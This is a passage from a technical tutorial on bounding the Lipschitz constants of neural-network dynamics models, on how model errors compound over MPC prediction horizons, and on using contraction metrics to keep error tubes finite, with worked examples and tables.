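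The norm of the single matrix W_N⋯W₁ is not always a lower bound on a network's true Lipschitz constant. It is the network's slope when every activation has slope 1, and a network may have no input where this happens. In the example above, the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues took this norm as a lower bound when they compared it with their LipSDP bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and they concluded that the true constants were very close to it. LipSDP can never return less than this norm, so agreement between the two shows that LipSDP did as well as its constraints allow. It does not show how far the LipSDP bound lies above the true constant.

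LipSDP still gave a much tighter bound than the product bound for deep networks. For a random network with 20 layers of 40 neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani report a product bound of 5,187 and a LipSDP bound of 3.2.

The drawback was the running time, because all the neurons enter one matrix, whose size grows with their total number. In the 2019 tests on networks with one hidden layer, 500 neurons took 5 seconds and 3,000 took 735, about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani describe the growth with depth as exponential, but their timings for 60 neurons per layer, 28 seconds for 10 layers and 417 for 25, fit cubic growth better. Cubic growth still rules out large networks. Fazlyab and colleagues reduced the running time by splitting a network into short blocks, bounding each block and multiplying the bounds. A network with 500 layers of 100 neurons took about 12 minutes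 this way, but the multiplication reintroduces the looseness of the product bound wherever two blocks meet.

### One layer at a time

The large matrix has a structure that makes splitting unnecessary. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so each block of the matrix is coupled only to its neighbours. One can then eliminate the blocks in order, much as one solves a system of equations by substitution. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, the procedure is

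M₀ = I

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i

L² = largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, Λ_i is a diagonal matrix that holds the weights for layer i, and M_i summarises everything up to that layer. In the two-layer example, Λ₁ = diag(0.5, 200) gives M₁ = diag(0.25, 100) and again L = 0.2. (The weights are 50 times those used before because this form of the inequality is scaled differently.)

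The elimination is exact for given weights Λ_i, but choosing them one layer at a time can loosen the bound. At layer i, the algorithm of Xu and Sivaranjani solves a small semidefinite program that involves only W_i, W_{i+1} and the summary so far, then fixes Λ_i. LipSDP chooses all the weights jointly, so it can accept a worse value at an early layer to get a tighter final bound. Any weights that keep every M_i positive definite give a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser. The layer-by-layer algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of layers.

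ECLipsE-Gen-Local is a family of three such algorithms. *Acc* uses one weight per neuron, *Fast* uses one per layer, and *CF* computes the weights from a formula without optimisation. All three also use the region in which the input lies, here a five-dimensional ball of radius 1. The table compares them with the product bound, LipSDP and their 2024 predecessor, ECLipsE, on two random ReLU networks with 60 neurons per layer. The bounds in the last three rows hold only inside the ball, while the others hold everywhere.

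| Method | Bound, 20 layers | Time | Bound, 25 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 2,694 | negligible | 106,596 | negligible |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 1.6 | 211 s | 7.9 | 417 s |
| ECLipsE | 4.8 | 37 s | 34 | 44 s |
| Acc | 3.8 | 55 s | 0.002 | 36 s |
| Fast | 4.7 | 23 s | 27 | 34 s |
| CF | 23 | 0.3 s | 206 | 0.3 s |

On the 25-layer network, Acc's bound benefited from a region where the function is almost flat. The benefit was smaller on the 20-layer network, where LipSDP, the older global method, gave the tighter bound. LipSDP beat Acc on 11 of the 20 small networks in the study. If a network is small enough for both methods, it is worth running both and keeping the smaller bound, since each is valid in the ball.

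The older method is impractical for larger networks. With 70 layers of 120 neurons, Acc took 24 minutes on a laptop and CF took 3.4 seconds. Xu and Sivaranjani report that on some networks of this class, Acc's bound was more than ten million times tighter than that of LipSDP run in blocks. Acc's bound covers only a small ball, while LipSDP's covers the whole space, so the gap reflects how flat a random network can be near one point more than the quality of the analysis. The gain was smaller on a trained digit classifier with three hidden layers, where the local bounds certified input disturbances about six times as large as the product bound did.

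Because solvers work with finite precision, they sometimes return weights that slightly violate the inequality. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore recheck the matrix after each solution and fall back on the formula if the check fails. A certificate should include this check, because the proof requires the inequality to hold and a solver can report success when it doesn't.

Research has since moved towards using the network's layered structure without first reducing it to a single Lipschitz constant. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) combines Lipschitz estimates with quadratic constraints to prove closed-loop stability. The size of the final matrix inequalities depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on the network's depth.

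### Restricting the region

A certificate only requires a Lipschitz constant that holds in the region where the plant operates. Within a small region, the slopes of many neurons cover only part of the range that LipSDP allows. For a ball of radius r, ECLipsE-Gen-Local narrows this range by running the ball's centre through the network, which gives the input v to each neuron. The summary M_{i−1} also gives a Lipschitz constant ℓ for the map from the network's input to the neuron's input, so the neuron's input stays between v − ℓr and v + ℓr throughout the ball. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 if this interval lies above zero and slope 0 if it lies below. For tanh, an input interval from 1 to 2 narrows the slope range from [0, 1] to about [0.07, 0.42].

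The safe rule is to take the smallest and largest slopes anywhere in the range. The paper also gives a shortcut for tanh that is wrong when the range includes zero. Between −1 and 1, the shortcut gives an upper slope of 0.42, but tanh has slope 1 at zero, so a bound based on 0.42 could be too small.

Narrower slope ranges in one layer give smaller constants for the next, which narrow the slope ranges there too, so the effect can appear suddenly as the region shrinks. Xu and Sivaranjani computed Acc bounds around one fixed point for two random networks with 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs.

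| Radius of the ball | Bound, 5 layers | Bound, 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1,804,000 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 938,000 |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 84,700 |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 |
| *Slope at the centre* | 0.235 | 0.0015 |
| *Product of norms* | 67 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |

(The 30-layer bound rises slightly between radius 1/125 and radius 1/625, which the layer-by-layer choice of weights allows. The value for the larger ball also holds in the smaller one.)

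The row for the slope at the centre gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the upper bound can be from the true value. Automatic differentiation, which training already uses to compute gradients, gives the matrix of the network's partial derivatives at any chosen point. The norm of that matrix is the network's steepest slope there, and the Lipschitz constant of a region around the point is at least that large. At radius 1/3125, the upper and lower bounds agree for both networks to the printed precision, so no other method could improve on them at that precision. At radius 1, the upper bound for the shallower network is 39 times the slope at the centre, but it may be much closer to the true Lipschitz constant, because the network could be steeper elsewhere in the ball. Evaluating the slope at many points in the ball and keeping the largest value can raise the lower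 bound, and it needs no measurements on the plant.

Like the sampled estimates of the model error's constant, the largest sampled slope can underestimate the network's Lipschitz constant, so it is not a safe substitute. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* notes that CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients using extreme value theory, often gives estimates close to the true constant but provides no formal certificate.

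Plants usually operate in regions much larger than a ball of radius 1/25. A convex region can be covered with small balls, and the largest of the bounds computed on them is a bound for the whole region. It holds even for two points in different balls, because the balls cover the straight line between them. But in five dimensions, covering a ball of radius 1 takes at least 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, balls of radius 1/25. At one second per ball, that is at least 113 days on a single processor. Splitting the region is most useful in two or three dimensions, or when the network is steep in only a few parts of the region and only those need smaller balls.

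### Which inputs and which norm

A dynamics model takes both the state and the control input, and a joint Lipschitz constant for the two can be misleading. For g(x, u) = 0.5x + 10u, the joint constant is about 10, but the constant that applies to two trajectories with the same u is 0.5. ECLipsE-Gen-Local can bound the constant for any selection of inputs and outputs, so an engineer can bound the constants for the state and the control input separately.

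The methods in this section bound the constant for the Euclidean norm. Fazlyab and colleagues give the conversion to other norms. If the certificate measures both inputs and outputs by their largest entry, the bound must be multiplied by √n for a network with n inputs. For the industrial robot arm that Knuth and colleagues tested, which has 14 states and inputs combined, the factor is 3.7.

Many learned models predict the change in the state, so g(x, u) = x + h(x, u), where h is a neural network. The obvious bound on the Lipschitz constant of g is then 1 plus the constant of h, which is never below 1. If h(x, u) = −0.5x, this bound is 1.5, while the true constant is 0.5. The error bound in a certificate based on 1.5 grows by 50% at each step, while the error itself halves. A tighter bound has to treat x and h together in one matrix inequality. Xu and Sivaranjani expect their method to extend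 to such networks but leave that for future work.

### Keeping the constant small by design

One can also train a network so that its Lipschitz constant stays below a chosen limit, rather than analysing it afterwards. Schoellig and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is *spectral normalisation*, which rescales each weight matrix during training to limit its spectral norm. If each of N layers has a norm of at most c, then by the product bound the network's constant is at most c^N. Training code usually estimates the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so anyone certifying the network should recompute the final norms accurately.

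The second approach builds the limit into the architecture by combining layers of limited norm with activations that preserve the norm of the gradient. ReLU does not preserve it, which can leave the network's Lipschitz constant below the limit. For example, |x| has a constant of 1, but the natural way to build it from ReLU, as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), needs two layers of norm √2. Limiting both norms to 1 halves the function. An activation that sorts pairs of entries avoids this. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), the activation puts the larger entry first, and the second layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and both layers have norm 1.

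A network cannot fit a plant that is steeper than its Lipschitz limit allows, however the limit is imposed. Suppose the plant has slope L_f between two states a distance d apart, and the network's constant is at most L_g. Between these states, the plant's output changes by L_f d, while the prediction changes by at most L_g d. The model errors at the two states therefore differ by at least (L_f − L_g)d, so at least one of them has a size of (L_f − L_g)d/2 or more. For the plant 1.5x on the interval from −1 to 1 and a limit of 1, this gives 0.5, which is the worst error of the best possible model, g(x) = x. More data cannot reduce this error. For such a plant, the limit therefore lowers the network's Lipschitz constant but increases w̄.

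A limit on the network's Lipschitz constant does not force such an error if it is at or above the plant's own constant, because the plant itself satisfies the limit. Where known physics supplies part of the model, the network only has to reproduce the remainder, so the limit can be as low as the remainder's constant.

Whether a tighter limit is worthwhile depends on how much of w̄ comes from L_g. In the wheeled-robot example, reducing L_g from 108 to the plant's 45 would lower its contribution to w̄ by 63 × 0.0001 = 0.0063. The largest measured error was 0.007, so w̄ would fall overall only if the largest error after retraining stayed below 0.0133. In practice, the error may well exceed this even though the limit permits a perfect fit, because limiting the product of the norms is stricter than limiting the constant.

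Evidence on how lowering a network's Lipschitz constant affects its accuracy comes mainly from image classifiers. Fazlyab and colleagues used two procedures to train networks with one hidden layer of 50 neurons to resist small changes in their input. As they increased the required resistance, test accuracy and the Lipschitz constant both fell. Xu and Sivaranjani penalised the network's derivatives, which lowered the local Lipschitz bounds at every radius they tried. Both the penalised and the ordinary network reached 98 per cent accuracy, but training stopped at that level, so the comparison could not reveal a difference above it.

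Neither experiment imposed a strict limit or fitted the dynamics of a plant, and limiting the Lipschitz constant probably reduces a dynamics model's accuracy more than a classifier's. A classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, so dividing all its scores by ten cuts its Lipschitz constant to a tenth without changing any decision. A dynamics model whose predictions are ten times too small is useless. For a controller, the reliable way to choose the limit is to train the model under several limits, compute w̄ for each from held-out measurements on the plant, and keep the model whose complete certificate is tightest.

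## Carrying the error bound over a prediction horizon

The bound w̄ covers one step from a measured state. MPC predicts many steps ahead, and after the first step the learned model starts from its own previous prediction. The error in the second prediction therefore combines a new model error of at most w̄ with the first error, which the dynamics may have amplified or shrunk.

### The recursion

Let x_k be the plant's state after k steps and x̂_k the predicted state, with the same inputs applied to both. The plant follows x_{k+1} = g(x_k, u_k) + w_k and the prediction follows x̂_{k+1} = g(x̂_k, u_k). Subtracting one from the other gives

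x_{k+1} − x̂_{k+1} = [g(x_k, u_k) − g(x̂_k, u_k)] + w_k

The bracket compares the model at two states under the same input, so its size is at most L times the current gap, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state. The last term is at most w̄. If E_k bounds the gap after k steps, then

E_{k+1} = L·E_k + w̄

bounds it one step later. Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives w̄, then (1 + L)w̄, then (1 + L + L²)w̄, which is a geometric series with the sum

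E_k = w̄(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

or k·w̄ when L = 1. If the controller knows its starting state only to within E₀, the bound gains a term L^k·E₀, as in *SJEPA* (2026). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a bound of this kind in its own field to Asadi and colleagues (2018), and gives compounding errors as a reason why many methods keep their simulated trajectories short.

The recursion has two versions with different assumptions. The one above, which *ATLAS* (2026) also uses, takes the model's Lipschitz constant L_g and requires the error bound w̄ to hold at the states the plant visits. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves the other, which takes the plant's constant L_f and requires w̄ to hold at the predicted states. The second version suits a controller with an error bound that varies from state to state, because the controller can evaluate the bound at the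 states it predicts. However, L_f is a property of the unknown plant, so an engineer can replace it with L_g + L_(f−g), which is never smaller.

Either way, the Lipschitz constant must hold on a region that contains both the predicted and actual trajectories. *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) attaches this condition to its proof. The error bound itself can show that the plant stays in the region, provided that the region contains a ball of radius E_k around every predicted state x̂_k. The plant starts in the region, so the bound holds for the first step and places the plant in the first ball. That ball is also in the region, so the same argument applies to the next step. If a ball extends outside the region, the certificate ends at that step.

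### Below, at and above 1

The table gives the bound as a multiple of w̄.

| L | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 |
| 1.8 | 22 | 445 | 159,000 |

When L is below 1, the bound never exceeds w̄/(1 − L), however long the horizon. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two states, disturbances of up to 0.1 in each and L = 0.85, so the error stays below 0.67. When L is 1, each step adds w̄ to the bound. When L is above 1, the bound grows geometrically. *MotionCore* (2026) derives a related bound for a network that simulates rigid bodies, and describes that bound as informative only for dynamics that hardly expand distances. A growing bound does not prove that the error grows, and *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation* (2026) notes that its own recursion allows geometric growth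 without requiring it.

### Why measuring again does not help

Although MPC measures the state again at every step, prediction errors beyond the first step matter because the controller must also find a valid plan at the next step.

The usual way to ensure this is to surround each predicted state with a *tube*, a set that certainly contains the plant's true state, here a ball of radius E_k. *Constraint tightening* then shrinks the constraints on the k-th predicted state by E_k, so that the plant meets the original ones. Suppose the controller finds a plan that meets the tightened constraints and applies its first input. The plant lands up to w̄ away from the predicted state. If the controller keeps the rest of the old plan, that deviation can grow to L^k·w̄ after k more steps. The old plan left a margin of E_{k+1} at that point, and the new one needs a margin of E_k. The difference between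 the two is exactly L^k·w̄, so the rest of the old plan still fits. (It is one step short, so a full proof also needs a region around the target in which a plan can safely end.)

With less tightening, this argument fails, and a controller could steer the plant into a state from which no valid plan exists.

### Continuous time

Physical models often give the state's rate of change instead of its next value. Let L_c be the Lipschitz constant of that rate with respect to the state, and let d bound the error in the rate. The gap then grows at a rate of at most L_c times itself plus d, which leads to

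E(t) = (d/L_c)(e^(L_c·t) − 1)

Tsukamoto and Chung (2021), in *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability*, prove a bound of this form for a learned controller under disturbances and say it is no longer useful for large t. Sampling faster allows more certified steps but does not change the certified time, because a step of length h has the constant e^(L_c·h).

The continuous-time bound has no counterpart to the discrete-time case L < 1, in which the bound levels off. For the system ẋ = −x, trajectories converge, but the Lipschitz constant of the right-hand side is 1 because it does not depend on the sign, so the bound grows like eᵗ. Solving the equation over a step of 0.1 seconds gives a map from one state to the next with a constant of about 0.905, and the bound then levels off. An engineer with a continuous-time model should therefore compute L for the sampled system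 wherever possible.

The bound is especially problematic for mechanical systems, whose state includes both position and velocity. Velocity is the rate of change of position, so L_c is at least 1 per second in the ordinary norm. After ten seconds, the bound is therefore at least 22,000 times the error d, even for a trolley rolling freely along a track.

### How long a horizon can the bound certify?

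Let r be the room between the predicted trajectory and the nearest constraint. The bound is usable as long as E_k ≤ r. For L above 1, solving for k gives the longest horizon that it can certify, rounded down to a whole step:

k_max = ln(1 + r(L − 1)/w̄) / ln L

When L = 1, the limit is r/w̄. When L < 1, the formula still applies if r < w̄/(1 − L), and otherwise there is no limit.

| L | r = 10w̄ | r = 100w̄ | r = 1,000w̄ |
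|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 16 | 29 |
| 1.05 | 8 | 36 | 80 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 13 | no limit | no limit |

Moving one column to the right reduces the one-step error w̄ by a factor of ten. Because w̄ appears only inside the logarithm, this adds about ln 10/ln L steps, or four steps when L = 1.8. Those four steps require 10,000 times as many samples, because the samples must cover a four-dimensional region ten times more finely. When L = 1.05, the same increase in data can add more than 40 steps.

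A smaller L helps much more. With r = 100w̄, reducing L from 1.8 to 1.2 extends the horizon from 7 to 16 steps with no new data. Training the network to have a smaller Lipschitz constant extends the horizon only until that constant reaches the plant's, because a network less steep than the plant has a larger w̄.

This calculation takes a minute and needs only three numbers. It is worth doing before collecting any more data.

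### A quadrotor that the bound cannot certify

Köhler and colleagues test their MPC design on a simulated quadrotor with ten states: three positions, three velocities, the pitch and roll angles, and the rates of those angles. The controller chooses a pitch command, a roll command and the vertical thrust. The quadrotor starts at a height of 2 metres and has to hover at a height of 10 metres, 3 metres along each horizontal axis. A wall stands 4 metres along the first axis, 1 metre beyond the target. Pitch and roll must stay within 45 degrees, their commands within 20 degrees, and the thrust command between zero and twice the acceleration of gravity. Disturbances change the three positions at rates of up to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres per second. The controller plans 3 seconds ahead in ten steps of 0.3 seconds.

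For comparison, they consider a tube built from the Lipschitz recursion, a method that Limon, Alamo and Camacho published in 2002. Here L is 1.8 and w̄, the most a disturbance can add in one step, is 0.15. They report that the tube is larger than the constraint set for horizons of three steps or more, and that a horizon of ten steps would require disturbances 99 per cent smaller.

Both figures agree with the formula. The tube's radius is 0.42 after two steps, 0.91 after three and 66.8 after ten. The paper doesn't state which constraint the tube exceeds first, but the angle limit of 0.785 reproduces both results. With that limit, k_max = 2.8, so the longest horizon that fits is two steps. A ten-step horizon would require cutting w̄ by 98.8 per cent, to at most 0.785/445 = 0.0018.

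Most of this tube is unnecessary. In the model's equations, the disturbances act only on the positions, and no other state depends on position, so the plant and the prediction have identical angles and velocities under the same inputs. Their positions differ by at most 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 metres after 3 seconds, and by at most 0.3 metres in the direction of the wall. The Lipschitz bound is about 45 times the true worst-case deviation. It also rules out the plan because of a possible error in the angles, although the angle error in this model is zero.

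So the benchmark is good evidence against using a Lipschitz bound in the ordinary norm, but weaker evidence that ten steps can't be certified without feedback. Köhler and colleagues use both feedback and a weighted norm, and certify all ten steps at the full disturbance.

In a second test, they remove these disturbances and instead let two coefficients of the pitch and roll dynamics vary by 10 per cent. Model errors now affect the angles and, through them, the velocities and positions. Over the 15-step horizon, the Lipschitz recursion multiplies an early error by at least 6,000, so they again rule the approach out.

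### A case where the bound costs almost nothing

*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same recursion. Like Alsmeier and colleagues, it replaces a slow MPC optimisation with a neural network that imitates it. It also tightens the constraints to allow for the network's errors. The example is an unstable system with two states and one input, each limited to the range from −2 to 2, and a time step of 0.1 seconds.

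The error enters through the input. If the network's input differs from the optimal one by at most ē, the next state differs by at most v₂ē, where v₂ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the input. This product takes the place of w̄. With v₂ = 0.26833 and ē = 0.00026, it is only 0.00007. The constant with respect to the state is 1.20143. Their published formula for the fraction by which the state constraints shrink at step k is

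1.74 × 10⁻⁴ × (1.20143^k − 1)

Over the five-step horizon, the constraints tighten by at most 0.02 per cent. Over ten steps, the tightening would reach 0.09 per cent, lowering the limit of 2 to 1.998. On a grid of starting states spaced 0.01 apart, only 95 points had a solution to the original problem but not to the tightened one.

The Lipschitz bound is the sensible choice here because a tube that relies on feedback would require designing and proving an extra control law to recover less than a thousandth of the constraint set. The ordinary norm also suits the system. When the input is −2, an error in the worst direction actually grows by 20 per cent in a step and keeps its direction, so it can grow by 20 per cent again in the next. Even so, the error bound from the recursion would fill the whole constraint set after 48 steps, or 4.8 seconds.

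Two things limit how far this example applies to learned models. First, Yu and colleagues assume that the plant model is exact. If it had a one-step error of 0.01, the ten-step bound would be 0.26, or 13 per cent of the limit, instead of 0.09 per cent. Second, such a small ē is hard to achieve. They chose it to satisfy their stability condition, then trained a network with eight hidden layers on most of a set of six million examples. When they tested the network from 100,000 random starting states, the error stayed within ē along the whole trajectory for 91 per cent of them. The guarantee therefore holds with a probability of at least 0.905 over starting states, at a very high confidence level. None of the trajectories in 500,000 further simulations violated a constraint, which suggests that the system tolerates larger errors than the proof allows.

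### Where the excess comes from

If the error bound E_k exceeds the room at any step within the horizon, the tightened constraints permit no state at that step. The optimisation problem is then infeasible from every starting state, even if the plant is already at rest at its target. Shortening the horizon avoids this, but the certified horizon may then be too short for the task. For example, two steps of the quadrotor's plan last 0.6 seconds, in which it can climb at most about 1.4 of the 8 metres to its target.

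Neither symptom reveals its cause, and there are three candidates.

The recursion uses L, the steepest slope anywhere in the region, at every step, even when the plant is somewhere less steep. In Yu and colleagues' example, the growth factor is 1.20 when the input is −2 but only 1.10 when it is zero. For a plan that keeps the input close to zero, the ten-step bound would be about 16w̄ instead of 26w̄. An engineer can instead compute a separate constant for each step, on a ball of radius E_k around the predicted state. If computing L over a smaller region noticeably lengthens the certified horizon, the worst-case slope is a significant source of looseness in the bound.

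An unsuitable norm can make the error bound far too loose. Consider a trolley whose position changes by 0.3 times its velocity at each step while its velocity stays constant. In the Euclidean norm, the one-step Lipschitz constant is 1.16, so over 50 steps the recursion multiplies an initial error by about 1,760. The true factor is about 15, because the position changes by 15 times the velocity over those steps. Measuring position in units 100 times larger reduces the one-step constant to 1.0015. Since changing units does not change the physical system, a certified horizon that depends on the units indicates a poor choice of norm.

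**The bound ignores feedback.** The recursion applies the same inputs to the plant and the prediction, whereas a real controller corrects deviations. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with w̄ = 0.05, the ten-step bound is 1.3, but feedback of −0.7 times the deviation keeps the bound below 0.1 at every horizon. The plan must then leave 0.07 of the input range free for the correction. Recorded runs under feedback that stay close together while the bound diverges are a sign of this kind of conservatism. Removing it requires a proof that the feedback makes trajectories converge, not just a better Lipschitz constant.

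Training a model to predict the state K steps ahead in one evaluation also avoids the recursion. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that the amplification comes from feeding predictions back into the model, and that direct prediction gives a tighter bound whenever its own error is below w̄(L^K − 1)/(L − 1). A certificate needs a bound on that error, which is hard to obtain because the model's input now includes all K control inputs. For a system with two states and one control input, the model's input has 12 dimensions at K = 10 instead of 3, too many to cover with samples. The constraints also apply at the intermediate steps, each of which needs its own prediction.

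### How errors grow in practice

Measured errors can be far below the bound and still large enough to matter. Tsukamoto and Chung simulated a cart that balances a pole for 9 seconds. One of their controllers was a network that imitated planned inputs but had no feedback law to return the cart to its plan. The learning error and the disturbance together changed the state at a rate of up to 0.75. Since L_c is at least 1 for such a system, the Lipschitz bound after 9 seconds is more than 6,000. Yet in 40 per cent of 50 runs the state came within about 3 of its goal, in a norm that combines position, angle and their rates. The real error in those runs was therefore probably thousands of times smaller than the bound.

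The other 60 per cent of the runs failed, whereas a network trained to imitate a feedback law that makes trajectories converge succeeded in all 50. Tsukamoto and Chung chose disturbances large enough to show this difference, so the failure rate is a poor guide to milder conditions, but the errors did compound. When Knuth and colleagues executed plans without feedback, the error likewise far exceeded the one-step bound.

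Error growth also depends on where the model is accurate. *Live in the Moment* (2022) compares two learned models of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by running each for many steps and measuring the distance to the true trajectory. Over 20 runs, the model adapted to the controller's current behaviour had a much smaller multi-step error than the ordinary one. L_f is the same for both because they model the same plant, and a single w̄ for the whole region can hide the adapted model's advantage entirely.

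These measurements cannot replace the bound, because the sampled runs may miss the worst case. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* therefore treats its measured multi-step gain as a practical monitor, not a certified constant. The measurements are still very useful for deciding what to do about a failed certificate. Any valid bound for the same controller must be at least as large as the largest deviation observed over N steps. If that deviation already exceeds the room r, no sharper analysis can certify that horizon, and the model or the controller has to change. If it is a small fraction of r while E_N is many times r, the bound is probably too loose.

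## Using incremental stability to keep the error bound finite

A certificate can rely on feedback to shrink old errors only if feedback has been proved to do so from every state in the region. The required property is *incremental stability*, or contraction, which means that any two trajectories under the same input, or under a suitable feedback, converge to each other. A plan is a trajectory of the model, so under contraction the effect of each model error on the gap between plant and plan fades over time.

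### A distance that shrinks at every step

An ordinary Lyapunov function measures how far a state is from an equilibrium. An *incremental Lyapunov function* V(x, z) measures how far apart two states are. Let z be a planned state, v the planned input, and x the state that the plant has actually reached. A feedback law κ(x, z, v) corrects the planned input according to the gap between x and z. Köhler and colleagues require three inequalities:

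c₁‖x − z‖² ≤ V(x, z) ≤ c₂‖x − z‖²

‖κ(x, z, v) − v‖² ≤ c₃ V(x, z)

V(x⁺, z⁺) ≤ ρ² V(x, z)

Here x⁺ = g(x, κ(x, z, v)) and z⁺ = g(z, v) are the model's next states, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants, and the contraction rate ρ is below 1. The first inequality bounds V in terms of the ordinary distance. The second limits the correction, so the designer knows how much of the input range to keep free. The third makes the distance √V shrink by the factor ρ at every step. The inequalities only have to hold while V is below some limit, provided that V stays below that limit throughout the tube.

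Let s_k bound the distance √V between plant and plan after k steps. The model's part of the next step shrinks it to at most ρs_k. The model error then moves the plant by at most w̄, where √V now replaces the ordinary norm as the measure of size. If √V obeys the triangle inequality, as every norm does, this gives

s_{k+1} = ρs_k + w̄

and, starting from zero,

s_k = w̄(1 − ρ^k)/(1 − ρ)

which never exceeds w̄/(1 − ρ), however long the horizon.

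This is the Lipschitz recursion with ρ in place of L. Köhler and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz tube is the special case in which V is the ordinary squared distance, κ makes no correction and ρ equals L. Contraction therefore means that the system together with its feedback has a Lipschitz constant below 1 in a distance chosen for that system.

A contraction rate ρ below 1 also gives early model errors less weight than later ones, whereas a Lipschitz constant L above 1 gives them the most. If the error bound at step k of the plan is w_k, the tube radius after N steps is the sum of ρ^(N−1−k)w_k over k = 0 to N−1, so the early errors have mostly decayed by the end. A contracting controller can therefore plan through a region where the model is poor, provided that the tube fits within the constraints there and enough of the plan remains afterwards for the error to decay.

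The three inequalities concern the learned model, so an engineer can check them without running the plant, and w̄ bounds the difference between the plant and the model. Together, they prove that the plant stays in the tube, but not that its trajectories converge to each other, because the model error could push them apart inside the tube. The trajectories do converge if ρ + L_(f−g) is below 1, where L_(f−g) is the Lipschitz constant of the model error, measured in the same distance and with the feedback included.

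### What the choice of distance is worth

Consider a system with two states and no input, x⁺ = Ax + w, where

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

At each step, the second state halves, and the first becomes half its previous value plus twice the second. Without error, every trajectory converges to zero. But an error in the second state doubles when it passes into the first, which makes the ordinary norm of A 2.12, so the Lipschitz bound after ten steps is about 1,600w̄.

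We can now measure distance as the square root of x₁² + (8x₂)², which scales the second state by 8. In these units the matrix becomes [[0.5, 0.25], [0, 0.5]], whose norm is 0.64. A model error of size w̄ has a weighted length of up to 8w̄, reached when it lies entirely in the second state, so the tube never exceeds 8w̄/(1 − 0.64), or about 22w̄. The bound also holds in the original units, because a vector's ordinary length is never more than its weighted length.

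A constant error of size w̄ in the worst direction drives the state to about 8.5w̄, and no varying error can drive it beyond 9.2w̄. The contraction bound is about 2.4 times the worst case, and a weight other than 8 would make it tighter.

| Weight on the second state | ρ | Permanent bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | none |
| 3 | 0.93 | 46w̄ |
| 5 | 0.74 | 19w̄ |
| 8 | 0.64 | 22w̄ |
| 16 | 0.57 | 37w̄ |
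| 100 | 0.51 | 204w̄ |

A larger weight lowers ρ but inflates the error, and beyond a weight of about 5 the net effect is a larger bound. A metric that weights some directions far more heavily than others is *ill-conditioned*, and it can give a useless bound even when its contraction rate is excellent. A design should therefore minimise the bound rather than ρ.

Knowing where errors enter can remove the inflation. If the model is exact for the second state and errs only in the first, the weight of 8 does not apply to the error, and the bound is w̄/(1 − 0.64), or 2.8w̄, compared with a true worst case of 2w̄.

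### Contraction metrics

For a nonlinear system, a distance that shrinks in one part of the region may grow in another. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, explain how to let the weighting vary with the state. They consider two trajectories separated by an infinitesimal displacement δx and measure its squared length as δxᵀM(x)δx. The positive definite matrix M(x) is the *contraction metric*. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed-loop dynamics, and Ṁ the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. In continuous time, contraction at the rate α requires

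Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ ⪯ −2αM

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue.

Each infinitesimal displacement along a path between the two states shrinks at the rate α, so the length of the whole path does too. The distance between the states is the length of the shortest path, so it falls at least as fast as e^(−αt), provided that the path stays in the region where the condition holds.

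Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this condition depends on the sign of the dynamics. For ẋ = −x, J = −1, so the condition holds with M = 1 and α = 1.

The condition also leads to a bound on how far a disturbed system strays from its target trajectory. Suppose that model errors and disturbances change the state at a rate of at most d, and that the eigenvalues of M lie between m₁ and m₂. The distance in the metric then grows by at most √m₂·d per second while shrinking at the rate α. If the two trajectories start together, their ordinary distance is at most

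√(m₂/m₁) · (d/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

Unlike the continuous-time Lipschitz bound, this one levels off at a value proportional to d, so halving the error halves that value. Tsukamoto and colleagues regard this as the main advantage for learning-based control, because a designer can treat a network's learning error as one more external disturbance. The factor √(m₂/m₁) comes from the metric and equals 8 in the two-state example with the weight of 8. CV-STEM, one of the search methods in the tutorial, chooses the metric by minimising an upper bound on the steady-state distance, and its objective includes the ratio m₂/m₁.

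Lyapunov methods can also prove that a system follows a target, but Tsukamoto and colleagues note that these methods need extra conditions when the target moves. Contraction theory applies to moving targets unchanged, which suits MPC because the target moves along the planned trajectory. Connecting contracting subsystems in parallel or in a hierarchy produces another contracting system, so an engineer can sometimes prove contraction component by component.

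### From a metric to a controller

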